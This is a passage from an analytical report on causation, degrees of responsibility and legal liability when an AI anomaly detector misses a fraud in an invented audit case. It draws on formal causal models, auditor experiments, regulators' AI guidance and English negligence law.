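No single fault meets the definition in this model, but two pairs do. The reviewer's habit forms one pair with the detector's miss and another with the switched-off check. Halpern calls each member of such a group "part of a cause" and says that people often mean these parts when they talk about causes in ordinary speech.

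A more detailed model adds what happened in between. F records whether anything flagged the entries, and A whether the reviewer actually accepted a false explanation of them:

F = not (D and S)

A = F and R

U = (not F) or A

In the real audit, A was false because the entries were not flagged. The analyst may keep A false and switch the check back on. The entries are then flagged, nobody accepts a false explanation, and the fraud is discovered, so the switched-off check is a cause by itself. The detector's miss is a cause for the same reason. The reviewer's habit is no longer even part of a cause, because changing it leaves the entries unflagged.

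### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. If a fact is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If the fact is not a cause, the degree is 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote has a degree of 1. The formula builds on the original Halpern–Pearl definition of 2001, under which the analyst may change other variables as well as hold them fixed, subject to a further condition that rules out Billy.

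In the simple model, the switched-off check and the detector's miss each become decisive once the reviewer is sceptical. That is one change, so each has a degree of 1/2. The reviewer's habit becomes decisive once either the detector or the check flags the entries, which is also one change, so its degree is 1/2 too.

| Fault | Simple model | Detailed model | Detailed model, reviewer always in character |
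|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's miss | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Switched-off check | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Reviewer's habit | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In the detailed model, holding A fixed means imagining that a reviewer who accepts every explanation receives a flag and doesn't accept the explanation. Chockler and Halpern let the analyst rule out unreasonable scenarios like this one, and the last column shows the result. The reviewer's habit then has to change before the check can matter, so the check's degree returns to 1/2.

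These numbers measure how close each fault came to being decisive. The first column adds up to 1.5 and the second to 2, so nobody could use them as shares to divide a £4.8m loss.

Responsibility also ignores what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example of a ten-person firing squad with one live bullet, the marksman who fired it has a responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. If none of them knew who had the bullet, each has a blame of 1/10.

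In the invented case, suppose the person who switched off the check saw a 2% chance of a fraud that the detector would miss, and thought the reviewer equally likely to challenge or accept an explanation. With a challenging reviewer the check's degree is 1, and with an accepting one it is 1/2 in the simple model. The blame is

0.02 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.015

If the firm's test records showed that nobody had tried the detector on repeated entries, that person arguably should have put the chance at 20%, which raises the blame to 0.15. Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be calculated from either the beliefs a person held or the beliefs they should have held. They note that their definitions leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter to moral blame.

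### What the modeller decides

The main objection is that the verdict depends on modelling choices that we cannot settle from the audit file. The reviewer's degree of responsibility fell from 1/2 to 0 because the second model included whether the reviewer had accepted anything, even though the audit itself had not changed. Chockler and Halpern found a similar change in their bottle example, where Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in a crude model and 1 in a more detailed one.

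Adding faults changes the numbers too. If the simple model also included an incomplete data extract that would have hidden the fraud by itself, every degree in the first column would drop to 1/3. Someone who wanted to make the switched-off check seem less important could look for more such faults to add.

Normal conduct is harder still to define. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes normality into account, because people's judgements of cause depend on it. But in an audit, "normal" could mean what the firm's manual requires, what its teams usually do or what this reviewer usually did. If most teams switch the check off, its absence looks like a background condition and the reviewer's conduct looks more like the cause. If the analyst instead imagines a reviewer who does what auditing standards require, the missing flag becomes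 a but-for cause after all.

Researchers in this field do not claim to have settled the matter. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve formal definitions and judges them largely by intuitions about standard examples. Halpern (2015) writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is right, and that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

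An inquiry can still use the method if it publishes its variables and equations and tries more than one model. In the table, the switched-off check has a degree of at least 1/2 in every column, so the finding about the check is fairly robust. A finding about the reviewer is not robust. It depends on how the reviewer would have treated a flag, which is unknown, and no choice of equations can settle that.

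### Auditors who discount a tool's advice

Reviewers may give a tool's advice less weight because it comes from a computer, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found experimentally that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when the contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

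An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment, which involved 170 senior auditors from the four largest firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each worked on the audit of an invented bank whose allowance for bad loans looked $28m too low. The firm's evidence was identical for everyone, but half the participants believed it came from the firm's valuation specialists and half believed it came from an AI system. The researchers also varied how the bank had reached its own figure, telling some participants that it had applied market data uniformly and others that loan officers had used their judgement.

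| How the bank made its estimate | Average correction, human specialist | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | 19.81 | 11.20 |
| Loan officers' judgement | 22.13 | 19.94 |

When the bank's method looked orderly, auditors who heard from the AI system proposed adjustments 43% smaller than those who heard from a person. When the method looked subjective, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Yet the orderly-looking method was no less open to bias, since the bank had used only the two most favourable of three price indices.

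The 170 participants exclude 29 people who gave wrong answers when asked who had supplied the evidence or how the bank had made its estimate. When all 199 are included, the difference in the AI effect between the bank's methods is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). Only 4% of the participants had used AI on an audit, so auditors who use it daily may behave differently.

Familiarity may not be the full explanation, though. Yamoah (2026) describes a study of highly experienced auditors that treats their aversion to AI-supported advice as a reaction to a threat to their professional identity rather than simple dislike of technology. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, suggest that auditors are likely to use the source as a mental shortcut, especially when they are not thinking hard about the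 evidence.

In these results, an orderly-looking explanation led auditors to discount the AI system. A manager who has posted 400 false entries can easily produce a tidy schedule to go with them, so it is more plausible that the reviewer in the invented case would have dismissed a flag.

### Reviewers who lean on it too much

Automation bias works in the other direction. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual division of the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. Reviewers are prone to errors of omission on the unflagged entries.

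One experiment with auditors comes close to this situation. The participants used a data-analysis test meant to detect fraud, and the data contained a warning sign. Some had developed the test themselves, and others had inherited it. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, 54% of those who had developed the test said more work was needed and took the matter to their supervisor or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. Most audit teams inherit their tools from a central department, as the invented team did. However, the experiment had no comparison group without a tool.

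Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment in which the perceived sophistication of an analytics tool biased auditors' judgements. This bias disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors were not sensitive enough to signs of misstatement.

Outside auditing, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers. The teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. This result seems to contradict the experiment on loan losses, where labelling the source as AI reduced its influence.

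The teachers could follow the AI by leaving a grade alone, but the auditors could follow it only by telling a client that its accounts were wrong. In both cases, the AI label made people more likely to leave the existing figure as it was. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it, and teachers and auditors differ in other ways.

If that account is right, the same reviewer can rely on a tool too little and too much in one audit. Suppose a ledger contains 100 false entries and the tool flags 60. The reviewer relies on the tool too little by accepting the manager's word on 20 of the flagged entries, and too much by never looking at the 40 without flags. In total, 60 false entries get through. False alarms make the problem of relying on the tool too little worse, since they are a common reason people stop using a warning system, as the team did with its check.

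### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Recent experiments give at best mixed evidence that an explanation solves both problems by helping the reviewer judge when the tool is right.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions and paid them for accuracy. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that explanations made the advice more persuasive, whatever its quality.

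Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the tool is right. If the two effects held at any error rate, explanations attached to a tool that is right 90% of the time would add 3.4 points overall:

0.90 × 4.3 − 0.10 × 4.6 = 3.41

A firm could reasonably provide explanations on that basis. But an inquiry starts from a case where the tool was wrong, and in that case the explanation probably made the reviewer's job harder.

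Experienced people may be affected too. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. Evaluators who received AI recommendations with reasons could make worse decisions than those who received the recommendations alone. One group had no AI, one saw only "pass" or "reject" from a language model, and one also saw a written rationale (Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*). Four human experts decided which answers were correct, which is a less reliable standard than a diagnosis because the experts could themselves misjudge a proposal.

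Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and lay people looked at images of skin. It too suggests that explanations can do more harm than good in some situations.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A citation to clause 14.2 should therefore help, because the reviewer can open the clause. A bar chart of Shapley values may not, because the reviewer has no quick way to check it and would need a bank statement to settle the matter.

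Reviewers also have to want the explanation. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people acted as lenders and could consult an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations that might reveal a penalty for non-White or female borrowers. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate. Chan did not study auditors, but a reviewer under pressure to finish an audit may similarly avoid an explanation that could create more work.

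### A blind re-review

These experiments involved groups of people using other tools for other tasks. To learn about this audit, investigators can give the file to new reviewers who don't know about the fraud, and show the tool's output to only some of them.

The investigators recruit 60 auditors with experience similar to the original reviewer's and assign them at random to three versions of the file. Each version holds the same 40 entries, four of them false, along with the evidence available before the partner signed. Anyone who asks about an entry receives the manager's written explanation. The investigators count the reviewers who are not satisfied with it and request outside evidence, such as a bank statement, for at least one false entry. The results might look like this:

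| Version of the file | Reviewers who requested outside evidence |
|---|---|
| No output from any tool | 9 of 20 |
| The detector's output, with no flags on the false entries | 3 of 20 |
| The detector's output plus flags from the restored check | 12 of 20 |

The first two rows suggest that the lack of a flag from the detector made reviewers less suspicious. With groups this small, though, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 8% of the time. With twice as many reviewers and the same proportions, that figure would fall below 1%.

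The third row, which is relevant to the but-for question, gives a 60% chance that a comparable reviewer would have pursued a flag (95% confidence interval 36% to 81%). If the inquiry concerns an ordinary competent reviewer, the missing flag probably mattered. If reviewers in general accepted such explanations, the figure would be about zero and the switched-off check would seem much less important.

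Several features of the exercise raise the numbers. False entries make up 10% of the sample, compared with 0.2% of the ledger, and people who know that somebody is studying their work tend to be careful. The investigators can disguise the purpose by including files with no fraud, but they cannot recreate the original deadline or a persuasive manager.

It is also hard to remove a tool's output from a file completely. If the team used the detector's flags to choose which invoices to inspect, the selection of invoices still reflects the output after the investigators delete the scores. If they remove those invoices too, the first group has less evidence than the second, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the tool.

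A design that needs fewer reviewers has each one record their conclusions before seeing the tool's output, then lets them revise those conclusions after seeing it. The investigators can count how many reviewers drop a concern because the tool flagged none. But deciding before seeing advice is a known way to reduce over-reliance, so this design probably understates how much the output influenced a reviewer who saw it from the start. The FRC suggests a similar safeguard for live audits, in which a reviewer may form an independent view of some or all of the material and compare it with the tool's output.

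The exercise cannot establish what the original reviewer would have done, however it is run. If 12 of 20 comparable people would have pursued the flag, the original reviewer could still have been one of the other eight, and the evidence of a habit makes that more likely. Past files can help. If the reviewer accepted 46 of the last 50 managers' explanations, while colleagues with similar clients accepted 30 of 50, the difference suggests credulity but does not prove it, because most explanations for flagged entries are true and the 46 may have been sound. The investigators would have to check those entries to find out how often the reviewer asked for evidence before accepting an explanation, and how many of the explanations were false.

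## What professional rules demand of the person who signed

Audit regulators can act even if an inquiry never finds out what the reviewer would have done with a flag, or exactly why the network scored the entry at 0.42. They decide in advance that the firm and the signing partner are responsible for the opinion, and afterwards they check whether each did what the standards require.

### Who answers before anyone knows the cause

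When the FRC announced its guidance on generative and agentic tools in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), it told firms and Responsible Individuals that they were still accountable for both the tools they deploy and the quality of the audit. It stated that "the human auditor is always accountable".

In July 2026, staff at India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), likewise wrote in *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* that auditors cannot delegate their responsibility and that technology "cannot be invoked to explain away an inappropriate conclusion". Jaspreet Bedi, an audit partner at Nangia & Co, told the Financial Express that AI does not excuse a deficient audit.

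In the US, the PCAOB's standard on supervision, AS 1201, makes the engagement partner responsible for the engagement and its performance. Other team members may help the partner supervise, but the partner remains responsible. A program is not a team member, so it cannot take on part of that duty.

A partner who has to answer for a wrong opinion is not necessarily at fault, and can answer for it by showing that the work met the standards. A team can also break the rules even when following them would not have exposed the fraud. In the invented case, if the reviewer would have accepted any explanation, the switched-off check was not a but-for cause of the missed fraud. A regulator could still find that the team broke the rules by switching it off without working out what the remaining procedures would miss.

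### Rules, guidance and drafts

In the UK, the FRC assesses firms only against the ISAs (UK), which are the auditing standards, and the ISQMs, which cover how firms manage quality. Both bind auditors whether they use a deep network or a spreadsheet.

The PCAOB's standards bind the firms that audit companies listed in the US. Under a long-standing rule in its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, an auditor who examines items because they share some characteristic has not taken a sample and may not project the results onto the rest of the population. This rule matters more to the invented case than anything regulators have written about AI, because scoring 0.50 or above is such a characteristic. Even if the team had cleared every flagged entry correctly, it could not have concluded from that work that the unflagged entries were sound. To reach that conclusion, it would have had to argue that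 the low scores were themselves evidence and show why they were reliable.

The PCAOB amended AS 1105 and a related standard in 2024, after a research project on data and technology. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. They cover computer analysis of electronic information in general and set no separate rules for machine learning.

Guidance explains how to meet binding rules without adding to them. Both of the FRC's publications on AI are guidance, and the FRC wrote the 2026 one for the central teams that build tools and methodology, not for signing partners. The Indian note has even less formal force. Its disclaimer states that it is not a policy, a standard or a recommendation, although it also states that firms should be able to produce evidence of the changes it describes. NFRA's staff explain that each principle restates an existing duty, so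 an auditor who ignored the note would breach only the standard behind it.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, held roundtables with 243 participants on how its quality standards apply to AI. According to its summary (IAASB, 2026), participants considered the standards resilient but wanted more practical clarity. The board is responding with four guides, which its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* describes as non-authoritative and free of new requirements. ISCA's *International News* (2026), from Singapore's accountancy body, dates the news of the first guide to 11 November 2026. That guide covers what an AI-enabled tool is, its life cycle, and how responsibilities divide between the firm and the individual audit. The guide on using and overseeing tools during an audit, which bears most directly on a signing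 partner, is not due until April or May 2027.

In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed new versions of three standards, including ISA 500 on audit evidence, and invited comments until 15 December. In June 2026 a UK committee of accountancy bodies, the CCAB, issued a draft statement on the ethical use of AI. The draft is still open for consultation, according to ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*.

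### What the draft standards would change

ISA 500 currently tells auditors to consider whether information is relevant and reliable before they use it as evidence, while the draft would require them to evaluate its relevance and reliability. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which attributes matter for the procedure at hand. They would then have to test the controls that keep the information reliable, or obtain evidence of its reliability in some other way.

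Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only once an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. A firm that uses an anomaly detector could argue that running it is an audit procedure, which turns the ledger into evidence. A regulator could reply that the detector's scores are new information, which somebody still has to evaluate. The Indian staff note supports the regulator's reading, because it allows a tool's output to serve as evidence, or as an input to evidence, only after the auditor has assessed the output's relevance and reliability. The IAASB also proposes a new appendix on applying the standard to what it would call "technological tools".

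A proposed change to a companion standard, ISA 330, could matter more. Auditors must currently perform substantive procedures, meaning tests designed to detect misstatements, on every material class of transactions, however low they rate its risk. The draft removes that requirement. If a classifier wrongly rated the retailer's supplier rebates as low risk, the team would still have to test them today if they were material, but under the draft it could end up performing no substantive procedures on them. According to the AUASB, the IAASB wants to rely on the stronger risk assessment that another standard now requires. To balance the change, the draft would also require auditors to stand back and evaluate whether their evidence addresses the risks they identified, but this wouldn't help with a risk the team had failed to identify.

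The draft ISA 500 adds no documentation requirements, so it would not make a firm keep the trained weights or the scores of unflagged entries needed for an inquiry.

In its work plan, the IAASB (2026) aims to finalize the new standards in the last quarter of 2027. The board proposes that they take effect at least 18 months after approval. On that timetable, the first calendar-year audits under the new standards would be those for 2030.

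### What "appropriately explainable" means

In its 2025 guidance, the FRC asks firms to document how they made a tool "appropriately explainable". It accepts approximate post hoc explanations for neural networks, so a SHAP chart can qualify even if faithfulness tests would show that it is misleading about a particular entry. That makes sense if auditors use the chart only to direct further work, which then produces the audit evidence.

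By the same reasoning, checking can replace explaining. In the FRC's example, a team uses a language model to research a client's business environment. If the team checks every output against the cited sources, it may need to document less about the tool, because it no longer matters much that an AI tool found the information. The FRC also allows firms to use components whose logic nobody outside the vendor can inspect, but suggests that firms may need to test them more. It takes the same view of language models whose training data the vendor keeps secret.

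In the Indian note, NFRA's staff separate how much a firm should invest in validating a tool before use from how much an auditor must understand about one result, which depends on that result's importance. They class a translation aid as low risk. But if the aid translates a side letter that decides whether £900,000 counts as revenue, the auditor needs to understand that translation well, for instance by having a second translator read the letter. The staff also tell auditors to evaluate the logic behind a tool's risk scores as well as the scores, but they do not explain how to do this for a deep network or whether a SHAP chart would be enough.

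Neither approach fits a missed item easily. In the invented case, the team relied most on the absence of a flag on nearly 200,000 entries, and nobody could use a bar chart for each one. A more useful explanation would have been a one-sentence warning in the tool's instructions that the detector may learn to treat a repeated entry as normal. For a partner deciding what else to test, an accurate account of what the tool tends to miss helps more than a faithful explanation of any single score.

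### Outputs that anyone could have checked

Courts and clients have already dealt with several errors by language models without asking what happened inside the model.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and received court decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the filing that cited them without looking them up. A federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He also penalized them for standing by the invented decisions when the court began to ask questions.

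An English case went further, because the court never established where the error came from. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist and denied using AI to write the document. The High Court reasoned that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used an AI tool and falsely denied it. Either was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, so the court did not need to decide between them. It chose not to start proceedings and referred her to her regulator instead.

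Deloitte's case involved a client rather than a court. Under a contract worth about A$440,000, the firm wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. An academic found references to publications that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

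In each of these cases, somebody could have caught the error by looking up a reference, and a cited case that doesn't exist is conclusive proof of the mistake. The professional's duty was easy to state because the check was quick. A team can also follow up each entry that an anomaly detector flags, but it can find the detector's misses only by checking the entries that weren't flagged. At ten minutes each, checking 200,000 entries would take more than 33,000 hours, and teams use a detector to avoid that work. These cases therefore support holding a partner to account for accepting an output that the team could easily have verified, but they help much less in deciding how much work the partner should have done on entries the tool didn't flag.

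### What a partner can show when the cause stays unknown

Judging by the standards, the partner has to show why it was reasonable to believe that the risk of a material misstatement was acceptably low. Four kinds of proof are relevant, and none requires explaining the 0.42.

To show that the tool suited the audit, the partner can produce the firm's criteria for using the detector and the team's record that the retailer met them. In the invented case, these documents protect the partner better than they protect the firm. The team may have followed criteria that did not mention repeated entries, because nobody had tested the detector on such entries.

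**Somebody had tested it adequately.** The FRC suggests testing tools on ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of cases and cases that probe known weaknesses. Indian auditors also have a warning against accepting a tool's "low risk" classification without periodically testing it. Such a test need not be expensive, but the choice of entries matters. If the team had drawn 60 entries at random from the whole ledger, it would have had an 11% chance of including a false one:

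1 − 0.998⁶⁰ ≈ 0.11

All 400 false entries were among the 8,000 that scored between 0.40 and 0.50, where they made up 5% of the total. Sixty entries from that range would have had a 95% chance of including one:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The team did not need hindsight to look there, because entries just below a threshold are an obvious place to test whether the threshold is right. It would still have needed outside evidence, such as a bank statement, to recognise that the entry was false.

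A signature on a review form does little to prove that a person really reviewed the output. A record of what the reviewer questioned, what evidence they requested and which conclusions they changed is better proof. NFRA's staff treat indiscriminate reliance on a machine's output as a possible breach of the ethical duties of competence and due care, as well as poor quality work. The reviewer who accepted 46 of 50 explanations would be hard to defend if the files showed no requests for outside evidence.

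**Other evidence did not depend on the tool.** This is the strongest of the four because it still counts even if nobody ever discovers why the tool failed. If m is the chance that the detector misses a fraud of this kind, and r is the chance that the rest of the audit misses a fraud the detector has missed, then the fraud goes undetected with probability m × r. Suppose r is 30% when the team chooses its tests without using the detector's scores.

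| Detector's performance on repeated fraud | Other tests chosen without the scores | Other tests cover only flagged entries |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% | 3% escape | 10% escape |
| Misses all | 30% escape | 100% escape |

The partner could not determine from the firm's certification tests which row applied. With independent tests, the worst result is 30%, which is still too high for a material fraud, so a partner who doubted the detector would have needed stronger tests. But in the right-hand column, the opinion depends entirely on the detector.

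According to the FRC's 2026 guidance, a tool that covers a whole population may provide less conclusive evidence about each item than a traditional test does. This is acceptable if the firm's methodology does not overstate how persuasive the output is and the audit as a whole meets the standards. A partner who wrote that the team had "tested 100% of journal entries" would be overstating the evidence if the tool had only scored them. The Indian staff also warn against treating full-population testing as a substitute for a substantive risk assessment.

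### Whether it is fair to hold the partner responsible

Regulators have settled who answers for errors, but philosophers dispute whether anyone deserves blame for what a learning machine does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the traditional view that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both, because its design determines what it does. But a machine that learns can acquire behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is properly responsible.

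The invented detector seems to fit his description. It learned from the retailer's ledger that a particular combination of amount and account pair was normal, and nobody at the firm chose that or knew about it.

Champagne and Tonkens argue in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of sufficiently high standing can accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does, even with no other causal link to its actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A signing partner's position is similar, since the partner takes responsibility for the audit opinion in exchange for authority, status and pay. The partner also keeps more control than an officer who has released a weapon. Nobody could foresee the detector's particular mistake, but the partner knew that detectors miss things and could decide how much of the audit depended on this one.

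That reply assumes that the partner had a real choice. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in a complex system can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator light led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. An auditor who reads "no flag" as "no fraud" makes the same kind of mistake, and the designers of the display share the blame for it.

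Partners can be in a similar position. In the FRC's journal-testing example, the firm requires its tool on every audit that meets certain conditions, and the audit software allows only the latest approved version. The partner cannot choose the model, retrain it or refuse it without good reason. If the firm also set the threshold, wrote the instructions and cut the hours available for review, it would be unfair to treat the partner's signature as free acceptance of every risk.

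Both arguments can be right. Accepting responsibility in advance explains why the partner has to answer to the regulator and cannot use the detector as an excuse, but how much blame the partner deserves depends on what the partner knew and could have changed. The FRC's rule also names the firm along with the Responsible Individual, so an inquiry that examines only the partner applies only part of the rule.

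### Who could have prevented each cause

Matching each possible cause with the people who controlled it is a practical way to keep the partner from becoming a crumple zone.

| Possible cause | Who was best placed to prevent it | What the partner could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| The network learned repeated entries as normal | The firm, by testing the detector on repeated fraud | Plan tests that did not depend on the scores |
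| The threshold was too high | The firm's central team | Have the team sample entries just below it |
| The data extract was incomplete | The audit team | Make sure the team reconciled the extract to the ledger |
| The team switched off a check | The audit team, or the firm by locking the setting | Ask what would replace the check |
| The team treated unflagged entries as sound | The firm, through training, and the reviewer | Challenge areas with no other evidence |
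| A vendor changed a licensed model without notice | The vendor | Very little without help from the firm |

The partner had a task in almost every row, which supports the regulators' position. But the firm was best placed to prevent the first two causes, and a partner could reasonably have relied on its central testing unless there were signs the detector was unsuitable. The switched-off check is the partner's hardest problem because the partner's own team decided to switch it off, and the Indian staff advise against changing a tool's configuration partway through an audit without reassessing how it affects the planned procedures.

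What the vendor provides depends on what the firm negotiates. NFRA's staff want contracts with vendors to cover audit rights and access to documentation that explains the tool, and they warn firms against relying on a vendor's accuracy claims without evaluating them independently. If a firm's international network buys the tool centrally, the firm should still be able to show that the network made proper checks. A firm that licenses a tool without such access has chosen to rely on something it cannot fully examine, and a partner whose firm requires the tool had little say in that choice.

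Audit regulators can discipline the firm and the partner but generally not the vendor, because they don't supervise companies that sell software to auditors. If the vendor's model caused the error, the firm's main recourse is its contract with the vendor.

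## Proving causation in a claim for loss

A company that sues an audit firm for switching off a check has to show that the check would have exposed the fraud. Damages compensate the company for losses caused by the firm's mistake, and the mistake caused no loss if the fraud would have stayed hidden anyway. A regulator can discipline the firm for the same mistake without showing that the check would have exposed the fraud.

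A negligence claim in England has four parts. The auditor must have owed the claimant a duty of care, and must have breached it by doing worse than a reasonably competent auditor. The breach must have caused a loss, and the loss must be of a kind the law compensates. The claimant must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true.

### Whose losses count

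In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Caparo bought shares in Fidelity and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3m, but Caparo claimed that it had made a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor. The law requires audits so that shareholders as a body can oversee the directors, not to help individuals decide whether to buy shares. The retailer itself is therefore the natural claimant in the invented case. People who bought its shares before the fraud surfaced generally have no claim unless the auditor took on a responsibility to them in particular.

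*AssetCo v Grant Thornton* (2019) shows how a company can win a claim against its auditor. AssetCo's senior managers were dishonest, and Grant Thornton admitted many failings in its audits. The High Court found that competent audits would have exposed the dishonesty, and that AssetCo would then have stopped spending money on failing businesses. It awarded about £22m, after deducting 25% for the company's own fault, and the Court of Appeal largely upheld the decision.

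Timing limits the retailer's claim in the same way. A better audit could not have recovered money lost before it began. Suppose the fraud cost the retailer a further £3m in the 14 months between the partner's signature and the discovery, and that exposing the fraud during the audit would have prevented all of that loss. The claim is then for £3m, whatever the total of the false entries.

A loss can also fall outside the auditor's duty even if the breach caused it. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the firm wrongly advised the society that it could use an accounting method that smoothed out changes in the value of its interest-rate swaps. When the mistake came to light, the society had to close the swaps, which cost it more than £32m. The Supreme Court looked at the purpose of the advice, which was to tell the society whether it could safely hold the swaps under this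 method. The cost of closing them was therefore within the firm's duty, although the society bore half because of its own fault. On this approach, the retailer's £3m looks recoverable, since one purpose of an audit is to reveal material fraud. The retailer probably could not recover its loss on a new shop that failed because a rival opened next door, even if inflated profits had encouraged it to open the shop.

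US securities law allows claims by many investors whom *Caparo* would exclude, but they must prove other things. Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, an investor must show that the auditor acted with intent or recklessness and that the misstatement caused the loss. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price is not enough by itself to prove that the misstatement caused the loss. A firm that honestly trusted a faulty detector may have lacked the necessary state of mind. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, warns of such gaps, though he notes that some US courts have combined what several employees knew or intended and treated it as the company's own state of mind.

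Congress reversed the burden of proof for one class of audit claim in Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, long before auditors had opaque software. The section covers investors who bought shares issued under a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The auditor of accounts in that document has to prove that it investigated them reasonably, and can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the shares to fall.

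### Finding a careless act

An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it in the way an employer is liable for its staff. The retailer has to identify something that the firm or its employees did badly.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that explains how English law applies to new technology, listed the likely failings in a legal statement in July 2026. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) summarises them as including poor due diligence, too little testing, ignorance of a tool's limits and weak oversight. An audit firm could not have escaped the risk of negligence by avoiding such tools. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that one of the taskforce's examples of negligence is an auditor who fails to use AI to look for fraud among so many similar transactions that people could not realistically review each one.

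US courts sometimes use the Learned Hand formula to decide whether a precaution was worth taking. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose testing the detector on repeated fraud would have cost £30,000 and removed a 2% chance of a £3m loss. The expected saving is £60,000, so the firm should have run the test. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that B and P are hard to determine for deep models, which tempts courts to infer from the accident that somebody neglected a precaution.

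### Two claims about one fraud

The retailer makes two claims. The first is that the firm should have tested the detector on repeated fraud. Suppose the court accepts that the firm would then have used a better tool, which would have flagged the false entries with a probability of 0.8. Follow-up would have exposed the fraud with a probability of 0.6, based on the 12 of 20 reviewers in the blind re-review who asked for outside evidence. The chance that the fraud would have come to light is

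0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The fraud would more likely than not have stayed hidden, so the claim fails even if the firm was careless.

The second claim is that the team was wrong to switch off the rules-based check. Investigators can run the check on the saved ledger and see it flag all 400 entries, so a flag was certain:

1 × 0.6 = 0.60

This claim succeeds, and the retailer recovers the whole £3m rather than 60% of it.

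Small changes in the estimates could reverse either result. The first claim would succeed if the better tool's probability were above 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The second would fail if the follow-up probability were below 0.5, and the re-review was too small to rule that out.

Instead of multiplying the probabilities, the judge might take the steps in turn, finding that the better tool would probably have flagged the entries, treating that as established, and then finding that follow-up would probably have exposed the fraud. The first claim would then succeed on the same evidence. Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem. Multiplying seems better here, because what matters is whether the loss would have happened without the breach, and that depends on both steps together. The retailer's lawyers would still have good reason to present the steps separately.

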